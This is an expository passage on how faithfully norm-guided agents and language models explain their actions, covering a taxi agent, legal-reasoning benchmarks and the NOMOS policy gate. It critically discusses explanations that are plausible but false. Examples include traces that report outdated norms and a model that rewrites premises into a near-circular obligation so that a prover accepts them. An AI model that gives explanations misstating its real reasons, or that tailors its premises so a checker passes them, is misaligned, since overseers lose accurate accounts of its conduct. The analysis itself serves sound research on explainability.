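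An explanation of behaviour is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the behaviour. The Narrator's explanation of the trip west is faithful because only one action was left, and the report shows which norms and values ruled out the others.

The norms often permit more than one action. On a calm day, for example, the taxi may have two permitted roads to the hotel. It takes the one to which its learned policy assigns a higher expected reward, but the Narrator builds its explanations from the answer sets and their traces, which do not contain these estimates. A passenger who asks why the taxi is taking the longer road would hear only why that road is permitted. A more honest explanation would add that the norms permitted both roads and that the learned policy determined the choice.

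Neufeld and van Berkel distinguish the question "Why did the agent do A rather than B?" from "Why should it do A rather than B?" The Narrator can answer the second question. The same answer also works for the first when only one action remains after the filter and the value step.

If the Narrator only punishes the agent during training, no filter checks the actions its policy selects. The norms influence the agent only through past punishments that changed its estimates. An agent can even behave correctly without any influence from the norms. The taxi without the Narrator failed to head for the destination only 0.39 times per episode, because it earns its reward by going there. A report that attributed this behavior to the taxi's duty to the passenger would be plausible but false.

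A learned policy can also look further ahead than the filter. Agents sometimes learn to break a norm now to avoid breaking more norms later. Neufeld and van Berkel leave such cases to future work and say that an explanation would have to compare the expected number of violations over time. An agent that plans with a model of its environment may be easier to explain here, because its predictions can be inspected. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) applies robot laws in defeasible deontic logic to such a planner. The laws can contain ordered duties, such as being at the destination or, failing that, heading there. The framework also distinguishes "social" agents, whose obligations override their intentions, from "deviant" ones, for which the reverse holds. An explanation of a robot's action would need to include the robot's type.

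A trace can accurately record the taxi's reasoning and still be wrong about the world, for example if the labeller mistakes heavy rain for a hurricane. Neufeld and colleagues concede that a reliable labelling function is a strong assumption in many real-world problems, and suggest that object detection could supply the labels. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) lets norms depend on what an agent believes, so a report built on its logic could present the hurricane as a belief rather than a fact. The trace can also misreport the norms, because whoever writes the norm base also writes the trace's English sentences by hand. If someone changes a norm but forgets to update its annotation, the taxi will follow the new norm but report the old one.

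*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) gives reasons a larger role. Its architecture uses Horty's default logic to determine which types of action are justified, and confines the agent to those. It separates a general theory of reasons from the model of the reasons present in a particular situation. Such an agent could report which considerations counted for and against an action, which is more informative than a count of violations. As with the taxi, these reasons would explain why the agent was limited to certain options, but not why it chose one of them over the others.

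### Language models and written rules

Someone had to write the taxi's norms in a formal language, but most rules that matter to people exist only as ordinary text. Language models can read such text, and *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) studies using them to translate legal text into the logic that the original supervisor used. Other researchers have the models apply the rules directly.

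*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of rules in real-world domains. It contains 6,232 tasks on American federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. A model receives the rules, the facts of a case and a question. It either answers directly or writes a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, which a solver runs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the hardest calculations. The models saw examples before writing programs for baggage fees, but not for taxes.

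| Model | Taxes, direct | Taxes, program | Baggage, direct | Baggage, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9 | 44.0 | 28.4 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 77.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 6.2 | 85.8 |

Newer models have since replaced all four. The margins of error are wide because the hard set has only 35 tax calculations and 80 baggage cases, but the gains on baggage fees are too large to be chance. Writing a program did not help on every task. On yes-or-no questions about tax law, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.0 when it answered directly and 43.9 when it wrote programs without examples (on a measure that averages accuracy over the two possible answers). Examples did not always help either, and they reduced o3's score on tax calculations from 44.4% to 15.2%.

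When a solver runs a program, the answer follows from the program's rules and facts. This gives the program an advantage as an explanation over the reasons a model writes beside a direct answer, which may have had nothing to do with that answer. But even a valid derivation may start from the wrong rules or facts. Dou and colleagues examined cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed at every attempt. In the housing cases without examples, 93.5% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In the corresponding tax calculations, 52% came from wrong facts, such as a person's filing status, and 35% from the wrong rule.

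Failures are also easier to detect when a model writes a program. Models that wrote Prolog gave wrong answers less often than models that answered directly, but they more often produced something that would not run. A program that will not run is preferable to a wrong answer if the agent can then refer the case to a person.

Dou and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the benchmark's remaining tasks. Its score on baggage fees, with examples, rose from 15.9% to as much as 60.4%, but its score on tax calculations stayed below 10% with every training method.

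Another approach is to let the model look up the rules. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the statute in a file and gave models tools to search it, instead of putting the whole text in the prompt. On the hard tax calculations, GPT-5.2 improved from 30% to 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%, but the smallest open model, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 34% to 11%.

Dou and colleagues conclude that such tools help frontier models and harm weaker ones, which they identify largely with open models, but their results are more mixed. The open model Qwen3.5-397B rose from 53% to 77%, the best tax score in the paper, and Kimi K2 rose from 8% to 23%. A ten-minute limit on each attempt also lowered open models' scores. With the tools that helped GPT-5.2 most, they ran out of time in about a quarter of their attempts, all of which counted as wrong. On baggage fees, however, every open model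 did worse with these tools than without them.

When a model looks up rules, it leaves a record of the passages it opened, which is useful for explanations. The record can show that the model never read an exception it needed, but not that it relied on a passage it did read.

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) has a language model express its explanations in a deontic logic so that a prover can check them. One medical example includes a reason to give a treatment, a reason against it, and a further fact that undercuts the reason against. The logic cannot express an undercut, so the model restated the fact as a preference, that in this situation the reason for treatment takes precedence, and then as a new conditional obligation to give the treatment. The prover accepted the result as valid.

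The paper presents this as a success because the model extended the logic beyond its usual range. The result is less satisfying as an explanation. The new norm makes the treatment obligatory whenever the further fact holds, which is close to what the explanation was supposed to establish, and it no longer shows what was wrong with the reason against the treatment. A checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the norms it receives, but someone still has to compare those norms with the ones actually in force. In the deontic argument calculus, the undercut could remain a separate conclusion, provided that the knowledge base included the clash between the two norms.

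Language models that act for users, for example by changing a flight booking, raise the same problem as the taxi. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles a company's written policy into checks that block any forbidden action before it takes effect. Like the Narrator's filter, these checks can report a reason for each refusal, but they cannot explain why the model tried that action or why it chose a permitted one.

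To measure violations, *NOMOS* uses a separate set of handwritten rules, 16 for an airline and 11 for a shop, so that the gate is not used to evaluate itself. In an audit of 160 actions, the verdicts agreed only half the time, which is no better than chance. The paper therefore resolves the disagreements by using the recorded facts, such as the cabin class, the time of booking and the baggage allowance, to recheck whether each disputed action broke the policy.
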